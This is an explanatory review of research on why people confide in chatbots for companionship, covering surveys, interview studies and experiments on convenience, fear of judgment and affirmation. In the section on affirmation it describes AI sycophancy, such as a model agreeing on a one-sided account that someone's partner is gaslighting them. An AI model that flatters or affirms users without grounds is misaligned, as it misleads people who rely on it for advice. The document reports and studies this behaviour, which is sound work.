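# Why people turn to chatbots for companionship: convenience, fear of rejection, and constant affirmation

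## What the explanation claims and the terms it uses

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Most users want information or help with work, but some also talk to it for company, comfort or closeness. This counts as companionship use even if the developer didn't design the chatbot for it. The usual explanation is that a chatbot is always available, cannot reject or criticise anyone, and nearly always takes the user's side.

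Take a woman who learns one evening that a colleague has got the promotion she applied for. She could ring a friend. But the friend may be busy, may think the colleague deserved the job, may mention the call to someone at the office, and will at some point want the same patience in return. Or she could open ChatGPT and type it all out. A reply will come within seconds, nobody she knows will think less of her, and the reply will probably tell her that her disappointment makes sense and that her work deserved better. If she picks the chatbot, the explanation offers four separate claims about why:

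- Chatbots are more convenient than people, because they answer at once and at any hour.
- They remove social risk, meaning the chance that approaching or confiding in a person brings rejection, criticism, gossip or a debt to repay.
- Their affirmation is attractive in itself. People like to hear that their feelings, views and actions are right.
- Affirmation attracts people most when they feel vulnerable.

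Popular accounts tend not to separate convenience, fear of rejection and affirmation. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, for example, gives the absence of judgment and easy access as major reasons for turning to bots, and adds that AI companions do not push back by default. But one of these explanations can be true without the others. A chatbot that listened, asked sensible questions and never took sides would be as convenient as ChatGPT and carry as little social risk, but it would not affirm anything. If the woman would be equally happy with that chatbot, affirmation is not what drew her.

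Testing the claim about vulnerability requires comparing lonely people with others, because an experiment could show that nearly everyone enjoys affirmation without showing whether lonely people enjoy it more. "Vulnerable" can mean a lasting condition, such as social anxiety or having few friends, or a passing state, such as sadness after a rejection. The woman in the example is vulnerable in the second sense, though she may have plenty of friends.

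### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

A companion app is a product designed to act as a friend or partner. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. Replika's users can name their character, customise its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle many kinds of task, and their developers do not present them mainly as companions.

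People also use companion apps for practical tasks and general-purpose assistants for companionship. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users at length. Some treated Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. Much companionship use probably happens on general-purpose assistants because so many more people have them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Americans who use AI for social, personal or recreational purposes and found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

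The distinction still matters because findings about users of one kind of chatbot may not apply to users of the other. Someone who downloads Replika has usually already decided to look for a companion, whereas someone who confides in ChatGPT may have first opened it for another task, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates range from 4% to nearly two-thirds, mostly because pollsters asked different age groups different questions. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked the narrowest questions. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Only 4% reported using them for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Among adults under 30, 20% used them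 for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

Pew's latest figures for teenagers come from autumn 2025, when it surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. The numbers may well have risen since. RAND, a research organisation, asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had turned to a chatbot for help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. It found that 19.2% had, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and that 63% of these users had told nobody about it (HealthDay, *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots*, 2026).

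Estimates are much higher when surveys ask broader questions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University classed 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", but its definition covered seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, while only 20% had used it for companionship when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of online adults, close to Pew's 4%.

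The results of surveys of young people also depend on wording. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026) covers a survey of 5,500 US students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category is broad and could easily include a 17-year-old in the same article who turns to a chatbot when she has too many tasks and wants help putting them in order.

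All of these are shares of people, and the shares of messages are far smaller. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji and colleagues, in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. In the paper's own sample of 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, the figure was 3.2% of conversations. Anthropic, Claude's developer, estimates in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that about 6% of some 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. Of those, 12% concerned relationships, so roughly 0.7% of all conversations were requests for relationship guidance. That count would not include someone who only wanted to vent.

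The two kinds of figure are compatible. If the woman who missed the promotion sends ChatGPT a hundred messages this month and two are about her disappointment, a pollster may count her as someone who seeks emotional support from AI, even though the other 98 are about something else. In the sample that Zhao and colleagues recruited, about four in five participants had used AI for social purposes at some point, although such topics made up very little of their conversation. The low message share is therefore evidence that companionship is a minor use of general-purpose assistants, but it doesn't show that few people have tried it. It also excludes companion apps.

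### Loneliness, judgment and agreement

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, defines loneliness as a distressing gap between the relationships a person wants and those the person perceives having. A student can therefore be lonely in a crowded dormitory, and someone who likes living alone may not be lonely at all. Researchers also distinguish state loneliness, which is how lonely someone feels at the moment, from loneliness that lasts for months or years. A product could ease one without affecting the other. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) considers both time scales, citing evidence that AI companions can relieve state loneliness and that heavy, emotionally dependent use can make loneliness worse.

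Fear of negative evaluation is a person's worry that others will think badly of them. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires that ask people how well statements about this worry describe them. Social risk, by contrast, is a feature of the situation, so two people can face the same risk of a friend's criticism and differ in how much they worry about it. If chatbots appeal to people because they remove social risk, they should appeal more to people who have more of this fear.

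Social risk concerns how other people respond, so it does not cover every danger of confiding. Someone who confides in a chatbot instead of a colleague avoids office gossip, but the company behind the chatbot may store what they type. In a survey of users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, only 31% had complete or a lot of trust that their chats were private.

Self-disclosure means telling someone personal things they would not otherwise know. It tends to grow gradually between people, and *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites studies in which users also disclosed more to chatbots as the relationship developed. People may disclose because they feel understood, meaning they sense that the other party grasps and cares about their situation. They can really feel this even if the other party does neither.

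Affirmation is a reply that endorses the user's feelings, views or actions, and it can be entirely appropriate. Telling the woman that it hurts to miss a promotion is affirmation, and it is true. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise the user without good grounds, which developers can accidentally strengthen in training. The chatbot would be sycophantic if it told her, based only on her account, that her manager was obviously biased. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a model agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after receiving a one-sided account.

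Her case is an example of social sycophancy, which means unwarranted affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. It is harder to notice and measure than sycophancy about facts, such as agreeing with a user who gets the date of a battle wrong, because nobody can look up whether her manager was fair.

### Three theories from internet research

Psychologists argued about online friendship long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Three theories from that period still organise the debate, and Hu applies them to AI.

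According to the compensation theory, people who have few contacts or face obstacles to meeting others gain the most from online interaction because it supplies something they lack. According to the enhancement theory, the gains go mainly to people who already have good relationships and can use what they get online in those relationships. For example, the woman with many friends might rehearse a difficult conversation with ChatGPT and then have it with her manager, while someone with nobody to talk to might get the same advice but have no one to use it with.

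The third theory, displacement, is that time or confidences that go to a chatbot may otherwise have gone to people. This can happen unintentionally. Zhao and colleagues point out that a person who asks AI for help with a task may miss the conversation they would have had by asking a colleague. They also raise the opposite possibility, that AI saves time and people spend some of it socialising. Displacement is compatible with either of the other theories, since a chatbot could comfort an isolated person tonight and still make them less likely to phone a cousin tomorrow.

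### How to read the evidence

Many of the studies report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are within the groups. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

If one group averages 42 points on a loneliness questionnaire and another averages 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, then d = (42 − 40) / 10 = 0.2. When we pick one person at random from each group, the difference between their scores averages 2 points, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. If scores follow a bell curve, the person from the lonelier group has the higher score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had the same average. This rises to about 64% at d = 0.5 and about 71% at d = 0.8. A small effect can matter across millions of users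 even though it is a poor guide to any one of them.

Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. Without it, a team that measures twenty outcomes can report only the one that happened to change. Zhao and colleagues preregistered an experiment that randomly assigned their 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, but emotional state did not change significantly. The researchers had preregistered hypotheses about both outcomes, so the second result counts as much as the first.

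Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. In the same experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks reported after one week that they were socialising more and were more satisfied with it, and these changes statistically accounted for part of the later drop in loneliness. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomised access to AI, not the amount of socialising. Some other change could have caused both these changes and the drop in loneliness. The researchers also labelled the analysis exploratory.

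Moderation means that an effect is stronger for some people, or at some times, than others. The claim about vulnerability is a moderation claim. Hu gives an example from a study that surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times, about eight weeks apart. Among students who felt well supported by family and friends, feeling supported by chatbots predicted lower loneliness at the next survey. Among students with little human support, there was no significant link. This looks more like enhancement than compensation, although the study could not establish cause.

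A correlation alone cannot show what caused what. In the Gallup survey that Gault describes, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Loneliness may have led them to AI, AI may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may have caused both. In the article that OPB republished from the US radio network NPR, Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the JED Foundation, made a similar point about the link between turning to AI in distress and poor mental health. The psychologist Anne Maheux added that preliminary data from other researchers suggest each may lead to the other.

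Hu followed the same people over time, which helps establish the order of events, but a third factor could still be responsible. Random assignment deals with that problem because chance alone decides who is in each group. However, most of the people who gave up AI in the two-week experiment had used it mainly for productivity, so the drop in loneliness is only indirect evidence about what happens when people give up a chatbot they confide in.

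## What users say drew them to chatbots

Most research on why people confide in chatbots relies on what users say in interviews or online posts. The largest collections come from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms in forums organised by topic. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from a forum of the same name for people in relationships with chatbots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums and took quotations from 3,930 that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers.

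Interviewers reached far fewer people but could ask follow-up questions. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) recruited 20 adults through companion forums on Reddit. They worked in the "uses and gratifications" tradition of media research, which studies what people seek from a medium and what they get from it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research institute Data & Society, interviewed 18 US adults who used chatbots at least weekly for their emotional health. Eight of the 18 also kept a diary for four weeks. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead used a written survey that allowed free-text answers, and analysed responses from 60 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others.

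Accounts like these can show that a reason exists and what it means to the person who gives it. They are a poor guide to how common the reason is, because people who post in a companion forum or answer an advertisement about emotional support differ from ordinary users. Namvarpour and colleagues also used search terms for attachment, distress and overuse to select posts, so their sample probably underrepresents contented teenagers.

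These accounts are also limited by memory, since many interviewees were reconstructing motives from months or years earlier. One Data & Society participant admitted, "I actually don't remember how I got started." Some motives are also harder to admit, since it is more embarrassing to say that you think your friends are tired of you than that they were asleep. Users can't reliably say whether they would have been as happy with a chatbot that never took sides.

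### Convenience and social risk

Many users who cite convenience describe turning to chatbots at night. One person Eom and Renner interviewed described waking up unsure whether they were having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, at an hour when they couldn't call a friend or therapist. Users value quick replies during the day too. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), a memo based on interviews and focus groups with 30 people aged 14 to 22, quotes a young woman who goes to ChatGPT first when she is having a hard time because people can take "two to three days" to reply.

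Some people mention cost when they compare chatbots with therapists, though cost cannot explain why anyone would choose a chatbot over a friend. A Data & Society participant could not afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate at BetterHelp, an online therapy company. A respondent to the survey by Hobbs and colleagues wrote that AI is "free, full stop, I'd rather an actual therapist in all cases."

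What friends do require is patience and some attention in return. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people, most of them Chinese and all aged 19 to 30, who had asked AI for advice about dealing with other people. One man observed that people who hear too many questions "might become a little impatient", whereas AI never would. A post in the teenage collection described a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that never asked for anything back. (Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrased the posts to protect their writers.)

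Users described several kinds of social risk, not only rejection. One autistic interviewee in Eom and Renner's study felt safer telling a chatbot certain things because people "would judge me for how much I overshare." An interviewee with bad experiences of dating said of an AI companion, "I know he won't hurt me," and a young person with what they called severe trust issues told Hopelab they needed assurance that their words "won't be used against me." Some of the LGBTQ+ respondents faced a more specific danger. One was wondering whether they were non-binary while living in a rural, religious area. Another had not yet come out when they asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation.

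A Data & Society participant said, "I can't help but feel judgment when I'm talking to a real person," and added that this happened even when the other person was not judging. This account fits fear of negative evaluation better than it fits social risk. A kinder friend would not solve the problem, because the worry does not depend on what the friend does.

Another motive is wanting to spare other people. "You don't want to trauma dump all over your friends," one young woman told Hopelab. Another young person had been confiding in a friend about problems with a partner until the friend went through a breakup and could not bear to hear about conflict. The young person switched to a chatbot "out of respect for them." *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025), an early report on the Data & Society interviews, quotes a participant who did not want to be "the friend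 who's always complaining." That remark mixes concern for friends with concern for how they see the speaker. The young person who switched after the breakup seems to have been protecting the friend, a motive the usual explanation leaves out.

Convenience and social risk are often hard to separate, even within one person's account. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees said that when "it's 2 am and you're freaking out", "you don't want to call your friend." The hour may have mattered, but the interviewee was talking about anxieties that felt too repetitive to bring to friends, and might not have called during the day either. A Data & Society participant used a chatbot for questions to friends who "just weren't available at the time", but also worried about burdening them, despite telling the interviewers, "You'll never be a burden to the people you love". Another participant gave up therapy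 because of its cost and later found the chatbot addictive, partly because "it doesn't judge you", so he might keep using it even if therapy became cheaper.

One of the men Wan and Hwang interviewed said that asking people for help embarrassed him, "like I owe them a favor." This feeling also belongs under both headings, because returning a favour takes effort and owing one is uncomfortable even before anyone asks for something in return.

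In *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) asked Data & Society participants what times of day they used chatbots. The usual answer was "When I'm alone." For some, being alone was the problem, but others valued the chatbot as a refuge from the demands of the day and presumably would not have welcomed a friend's company then.

The available counts do not show whether convenience or social risk matters more. Namvarpour and colleagues put constant availability, anonymity and low perceived judgment into a single theme, so the 1,553 posts under it cannot be divided between the two. Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted the benefits separately and found support that is always available in 11.9% of posts, a safe space to express emotions in 9.9% and the absence of judgment in 5.0%. These percentages are rough. The researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 label the posts,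 then repeated the work with another model, GPT-5-nano. On questions that allowed several answers, the two models agreed on only about half of all the labels that either had assigned.

In the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, LGBTQ+ respondents were less likely than the comparison group to have used a chatbot for the 15 health and relationship problems covered, by an average of 8.5 percentage points. This is an indirect test of whether social risk draws people to chatbots. If it does, the LGBTQ+ respondents should have used them more, because many LGBTQ+ people have good reason to be careful about whom they confide in. The estimate is uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people, and the 95% credible interval runs from 18.6 points lower to 0.5 points higher.

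The free-text answers suggest why the prediction might fail. Several respondents had friends and family they preferred to ask. Others feared that a chatbot could expose them. One transgender man who otherwise liked chatbots would not mention his gender to one in case it was "somehow hooked up to the government". People with something to hide can therefore be drawn to a chatbot or avoid it, depending on whom they are hiding it from.

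### People who started with a practical task

Many users say they never decided to confide in a chatbot, though all of these reasons could explain such a decision. About 250 of the 1,506 posts from the Reddit forum mentioned how the relationship started. The table shows the main ways these relationships began, as shares of all posts.

| How the relationship began | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Unintentionally, all routes | 10.2% |
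| Unintentionally, through practical tasks | 6.6% |
| Unintentionally, through entertainment | 1.8% |
| Unintentionally, through curiosity | 1.5% |
| Deliberately, all reasons | 6.5% |
| Deliberately, to find a relationship | 2.3% |
| Deliberately, to relieve loneliness | 1.2% |
| Deliberately, for therapeutic support | 1.1% |
| Not stated | 83.3% |

In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' data, about 61% of the posts that gave an origin for the AI companionship described an accidental start and 39% a deliberate one. Deliberate starts were therefore more common than their conclusion that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" suggests.

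The true share of people who set out to find a companion may well be higher. Posts in this forum mentioned ChatGPT far more often than Replika (36.7% against 1.6%), and people who downloaded Replika for companionship have their own forums. Members also have a reason to stress that they weren't looking for a companion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that such origin stories let people present themselves as sensible adults who happened to find love, rather than as desperate. Some members directly reject the stereotype that they are lonely: "I'm not lonely. I have a family, hobbies, social connections".

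Interviewers also heard from people who first used chatbots for practical help and became attached later. One person Eom and Renner interviewed had created an AI character for help learning a new job in healthcare. They talked every day, the conversation moved beyond work, and the person recalled, "At one point, I started calling her a friend." Most of the Data & Society participants had also begun with schoolwork, planning or information. Vecchione and colleagues call this change "relational drift", a term they take from another researcher, and report that many people did not notice it as it happened. One participant noticed only after wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

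Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the way people come to confide in chatbots to a friendship between colleagues, who work together for a while before one of them mentions something personal. A worker who asks for help with a tense email may end up venting about the recipient. Part of their evidence is the Reddit analysis by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

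In an experiment run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the preference for a human fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among participants assigned to non-personal topics.

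That last result suggests that practical use alone does not make people want to confide in a chatbot, and that this desire grows once the conversation turns personal. However, the experiment measured stated preferences, so it cannot show how often a conversation about a spreadsheet turns personal when nobody has set the topic.

The woman who missed the promotion might open ChatGPT to write a gracious note to the colleague who got the job, mention that she had applied for it too, and receive a kind reply. She would not have opened the program to avoid her friends, but if she comes back the next evening to say more, it may be because she does not want to bore them with it. Avoidance is therefore not the starting motive for people who drift into companionship as she did, but it could be a reason they continue.

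Other people turn to chatbots much more deliberately. Many of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed described AI as a last resort. One had already asked people she knew but "wasn't very satisfied with the answers", so she neither drifted into using AI nor turned to it out of fear of approaching people.

### People who want less agreement than their friends give

Wan and Hwang found a motive that contradicts the claim that people turn to chatbots for affirmation. Most of their interviewees said that friends and family supported them so much that it was hard to find out whether they were in the wrong. "With female friends, they'll almost always take your side," said a woman who wanted an outsider's view of a problem with a man. Another said she sometimes wondered whether she had made a mistake, but the people close to her would "just back you unconditionally".

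This is not limited to young Chinese adults. A young woman told Hopelab that she asked ChatGPT "am I in the wrong?" because the people around her might be biased in her favour. At least six respondents in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues valued chatbots as an outside party to a conflict. These users go to a chatbot to get away from their friends' affirmation.

Some users dislike how much chatbots agree with them. One survey respondent called chatbots "too pro-me". Many Data & Society participants had written standing instructions telling their chatbot not to flatter them, and one wished it "would fight with me a little bit more." These users kept using the chatbot anyway, so they may put up with constant agreement for the sake of convenience or privacy.

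At other times, the chatbot offered the other person's perspective instead of only affirming the user. One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees had lost all her money to a scammer, and when she told her parents, they seemed to blame her. The chatbot suggested that they were probably worried. She later explained her feelings to them, and the tension eased.

The interviews record what people wanted and how the advice struck them, but they do not establish how often chatbots are this even-handed. A person who believes a chatbot is neutral may be slow to notice when it is simply agreeing with her. Wan and Hwang recruited people who used AI for advice about communication, and someone who asks how to handle a quarrel is probably more open to criticism than someone who only wants to vent.

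Many users want support, but by support they do not always mean agreement. A young woman told Hopelab that her best friend sometimes treated her worries as a joke, and that she did not have to hide anything from AI. She was complaining about not being taken seriously rather than about disagreement. A chatbot could acknowledge that she was upset and still tell her she had misread the situation. Wan and Hwang's interviewees wanted something like this during quarrels, when they looked for both emotional support and an analysis of what had happened.

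One teenager who spoke to Hopelab thought AI's agreement was both its attraction and its danger. She said AI "agrees with whatever you want to hear" and asked why anyone who had that would talk to a person who might disagree. Her account and those of Wan and Hwang's interviewees can be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Together they show that affirmation does not draw everyone. Some of the LGBTQ+ respondents who valued it most had few people to turn to, so whether it appeals more to people in distress is a question for later experiments.

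### Practising before talking to people

Some users turn to chatbots to prepare for talking to people. In the teenage collection, one writer practised romantic conversations with an AI character and then found the confidence to confess to a crush. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than trying them with someone they knew. One of the adults Eom and Renner interviewed built a "social relationship simulator", with characters modelled on different attachment styles, or ways of handling closeness.

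People outside companion forums also use chatbots to rehearse. The survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center found users who roleplay situations they might face in romantic or other settings. Some of the young people in Hopelab's study wanted help with a difficult conversation at work or an email to a grieving friend.

Some users rehearse conversations that might go badly, which makes the social risk easier to take, whereas the usual explanation is that people turn to chatbots to avoid that risk. If the practice works, these users should eventually need the chatbot less, and some of them do. One man interviewed by Wan and Hwang credited AI with helping him win his girlfriend, having repeatedly asked it what to do next. He said he could now handle similar situations on his own. Interviewees who felt that AI had improved their relationships tended to cut back, while many who saw little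 improvement kept using it for immediate help or comfort. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees used a chat to analyse social interactions every day for six months and then deleted it, saying "It was like a successful therapy".

However, people who succeed may be more likely to post about it than those who practise for months without ever approaching their crush. Practice can also coexist with withdrawal. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots and heard accounts of both greater social confidence and retreat from other people. One teenager posted about feeling guilty for pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real.

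## Fear of being judged by a person and by a machine

Several users in these interviews said they felt judged when they talked to people. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a human listener by giving everyone the same reply and varying only whether they believe it comes from a person or a machine.

### ELIZA and the virtual interviewer

People confided in computers long before any program could give advice or take sides. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns most of a patient's remarks into questions. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, the program scanned each sentence for keywords, split it around the most important one and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could pick out "you" and "me", drop the opening words and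 answer "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it usually printed a remark with no content.

IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts how students and colleagues told ELIZA about problems in their lives and relationships. They still felt close to it after its creator, Weizenbaum, explained that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it, insisted that he leave the room so she could use it in private. Weizenbaum thought that users supplied the understanding themselves. Someone who hears a vague question from a therapist assumes it has a purpose, which preserves the "sense of being heard and understood".

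ELIZA came close to a chatbot that listens, asks sensible questions and never takes sides. It could print that it was sorry to hear someone was depressed, but it could not assess whether the user was right about anything. Its appeal is some evidence that people will confide in a machine that offers very little affirmation. But the evidence is anecdotal, and Weizenbaum did not compare ELIZA with a human listener. His secretary might have told a friend the same things and just not wanted her boss to read them.

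In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) directly tested the effect of a human listener. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for an interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked questions such as how easily they slept and what they were most proud of. The experimenters told some participants that a computer controlled the character, and others that a person in another room was watching them and choosing its lines. They also varied who really controlled it, so some participants who thought they were alone with a machine had a human audience.

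People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation during the interview (16.54 on a questionnaire) than those who believed a person was in control (18.61). Who actually controlled the character made no significant difference. The researchers report the effect of belief as d = 0.75, but their averages and test statistic imply about 0.4, a small to medium effect.

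The analysis excluded 64 people who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways, such as how trusting they are. The human condition also involved a hidden observer, which is quite different from calling a friend. One participant complained about the supposed listeners: "I don't even know these people."

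### Less fear without more disclosure

Gratch and colleagues expected that people who were less afraid of being judged would be more open. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published a fuller version of their research. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people did disclose more when they thought they were talking only to a computer.

Later experiments have mostly supported the finding about fear but not the one about disclosure. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people disclosed personal matters to either a chatbot or a human. They feared judgment less with the chatbot but trusted the human more, and they rated their disclosures as equally intimate in both cases. *Replika in the Metaverse* cites a study of 98 people by Ho and colleagues in which disclosing to a chatbot brought the same emotional benefit as disclosing to a person.

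Other researchers found the reverse of the 2014 result. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot, and felt more supported by it, when they believed it was a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports that AI had this advantage over humans only when people thought it was human. The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections* adds that people wrote shorter replies when they believed their partner was an AI, although they still came to feel closer to it.

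Studies of robots have had similarly mixed results. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites one study in which people disclosed more to a human than to a humanoid robot, and another in which people felt less tense with a robot than with a human.

These results make sense if people weigh safety against the value of being heard. Because a chatbot doesn't judge them, people can feel more comfortable confiding in it without confiding more. The woman who missed the promotion may feel less exposed when she types to ChatGPT, but she may also see less point in telling it the whole story, because it has never met her manager and won't ask her about it next week.

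### Comfort after exclusion and rudeness

The 2014 interview was a kind of health screening, and few people open a chatbot for that. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020) studied people just after an unpleasant social experience. They asked 128 people in a London laboratory to write a profile for what looked like a small social network, but the six other members were scripts. Each participant's profile received one "like", while the others averaged four, and participants' mood fell.

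Half of them then discussed the experience with Rose, an animated chatbot that spoke aloud and offered sympathy. They answered mostly by choosing from menus. The other half answered the same questions on a form that only thanked them for their feedback. On a seven-point scale, mood afterwards averaged 3.77 in the Rose group and 3.45 in the form group (d = 0.37), both slightly below the neutral midpoint.

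This experiment cannot show that people prefer chatbots because they fear rejection, since a form cannot reject anyone either. Rose also differed from the form in having a face, a voice and sympathetic replies. Some of those replies gave affirmation without good grounds. When participants thought that the others had not liked their profile, Rose told them not to take it personally because the others had surely been "distracted during the task". The better mood could have come from sympathy, this reassurance or having something to talk to.

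Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, compared support from AI with support from humans. They ran six experiments with 3,341 employed US adults, focusing on minor upsets such as a rude supervisor or a disagreement with a colleague. They theorized that people see AI as having little capacity to feel or to care about others. People should therefore worry less about what an AI thinks of them and feel better after receiving its support. They should also expect little empathy from it, so an ordinary sympathetic reply comes as a pleasant surprise.

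In a pilot study, another 199 people rated humans' capacity to judge others negatively at 6.20 on a seven-point scale and AI's at 3.76. For empathy, the ratings were 6.41 and 2.69. The questions were about what humans and AI are capable of in general, so someone could agree that humans are capable of harsh judgment and still expect a close friend to be kind.

The main experiments compared support in different ways. They measured fear and effectiveness on five-point scales. On the empathy scale, 50 meant that the supporter was as empathetic as expected, and higher scores meant more empathetic than expected.

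| Experiment | People | Support compared | Result for AI against human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | The same recorded message, supposedly from an AI or a co-worker | Fear 3.00 against 3.45 (d = 0.44) |
| 2 | 1,099 | The same recorded message, supposedly from an AI, a co-worker or a hotline worker | Fear 2.80 against 3.17 for both human groups combined (d = 0.34) |
| 3 | 448 | One live reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo or a real person | Fear 1.39 against 1.74 (d = 0.43) |
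| 4 | 499 | The same GPT-4o chatbot, introduced as an AI or a hotline worker | Empathy 71.9 against 65.5 (d = 0.28) |
| 5 | 294 | The same GPT-4o chatbot, introduced as an AI or a hotline worker | Empathy 59.3 against 50.1 (d = 0.35); effectiveness 3.00 against 2.59 (d = 0.33) |
| 6 | 401 | A live conversation with GPT-4o or a real person | No significant difference in effectiveness |

In the first experiment, participants imagined working in a university bookshop and arriving half an hour late because of a traffic jam. They heard a recording of their supervisor being rude when they tried to explain. They then wrote about the encounter, supposedly to a co-worker or an AI, and heard a recorded message of support. Afterwards they rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel worried about being judged by [support giver]" and reported their mood, anxiety and stress.

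Participants who thought the message came from an AI had less fear of negative evaluation. They also reported less anxiety (d = 0.57), less stress (d = 0.37) and less negative emotion (d = 0.28). Because everyone heard the same message, neither better wording nor more affirmation can explain the differences. This is the clearest evidence that people can find support from a machine more comfortable for reasons unrelated to how much it agrees with them.

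The second experiment added a stranger who worked at a support hotline. People feared the stranger's judgment (3.12 on average) about as much as the co-worker's (3.21). Unlike a hotline worker, a co-worker could repeat the story at work, so the similar averages fit a general discomfort with being judged by any person better than a fear of practical consequences. The effects of AI support on well-being were smaller than in the first experiment, ranging from 0.23 for negative emotion to 0.30 for anxiety.

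Raveendhran and Foulk say the lower fear of being judged improved well-being, but these two experiments didn't include a group without support or measure participants' feelings before the message arrived. We therefore can't tell whether the AI label made the support more soothing or the human label added a new worry.

### When a real person replies

The third experiment was more realistic. Participants described an actual bad encounter and received one live reply, either from GPT-3.5 Turbo or from a person the researchers had recruited. Fear was again lower with AI, but negative emotion, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

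Raveendhran and Foulk predicted an indirect effect, in which AI would reduce fear and lower fear would go with better well-being. They found one for all three outcomes. For anxiety, it was between 0.05 and 0.18 points on the five-point scale. But the overall effect also includes everything else that differs between the groups, so if it is close to zero, something else about the AI replies probably cancelled the benefit of lower fear. Perhaps people valued a reply more when a stranger had taken the trouble to write it. The link between fear and well-being is also only a correlation.

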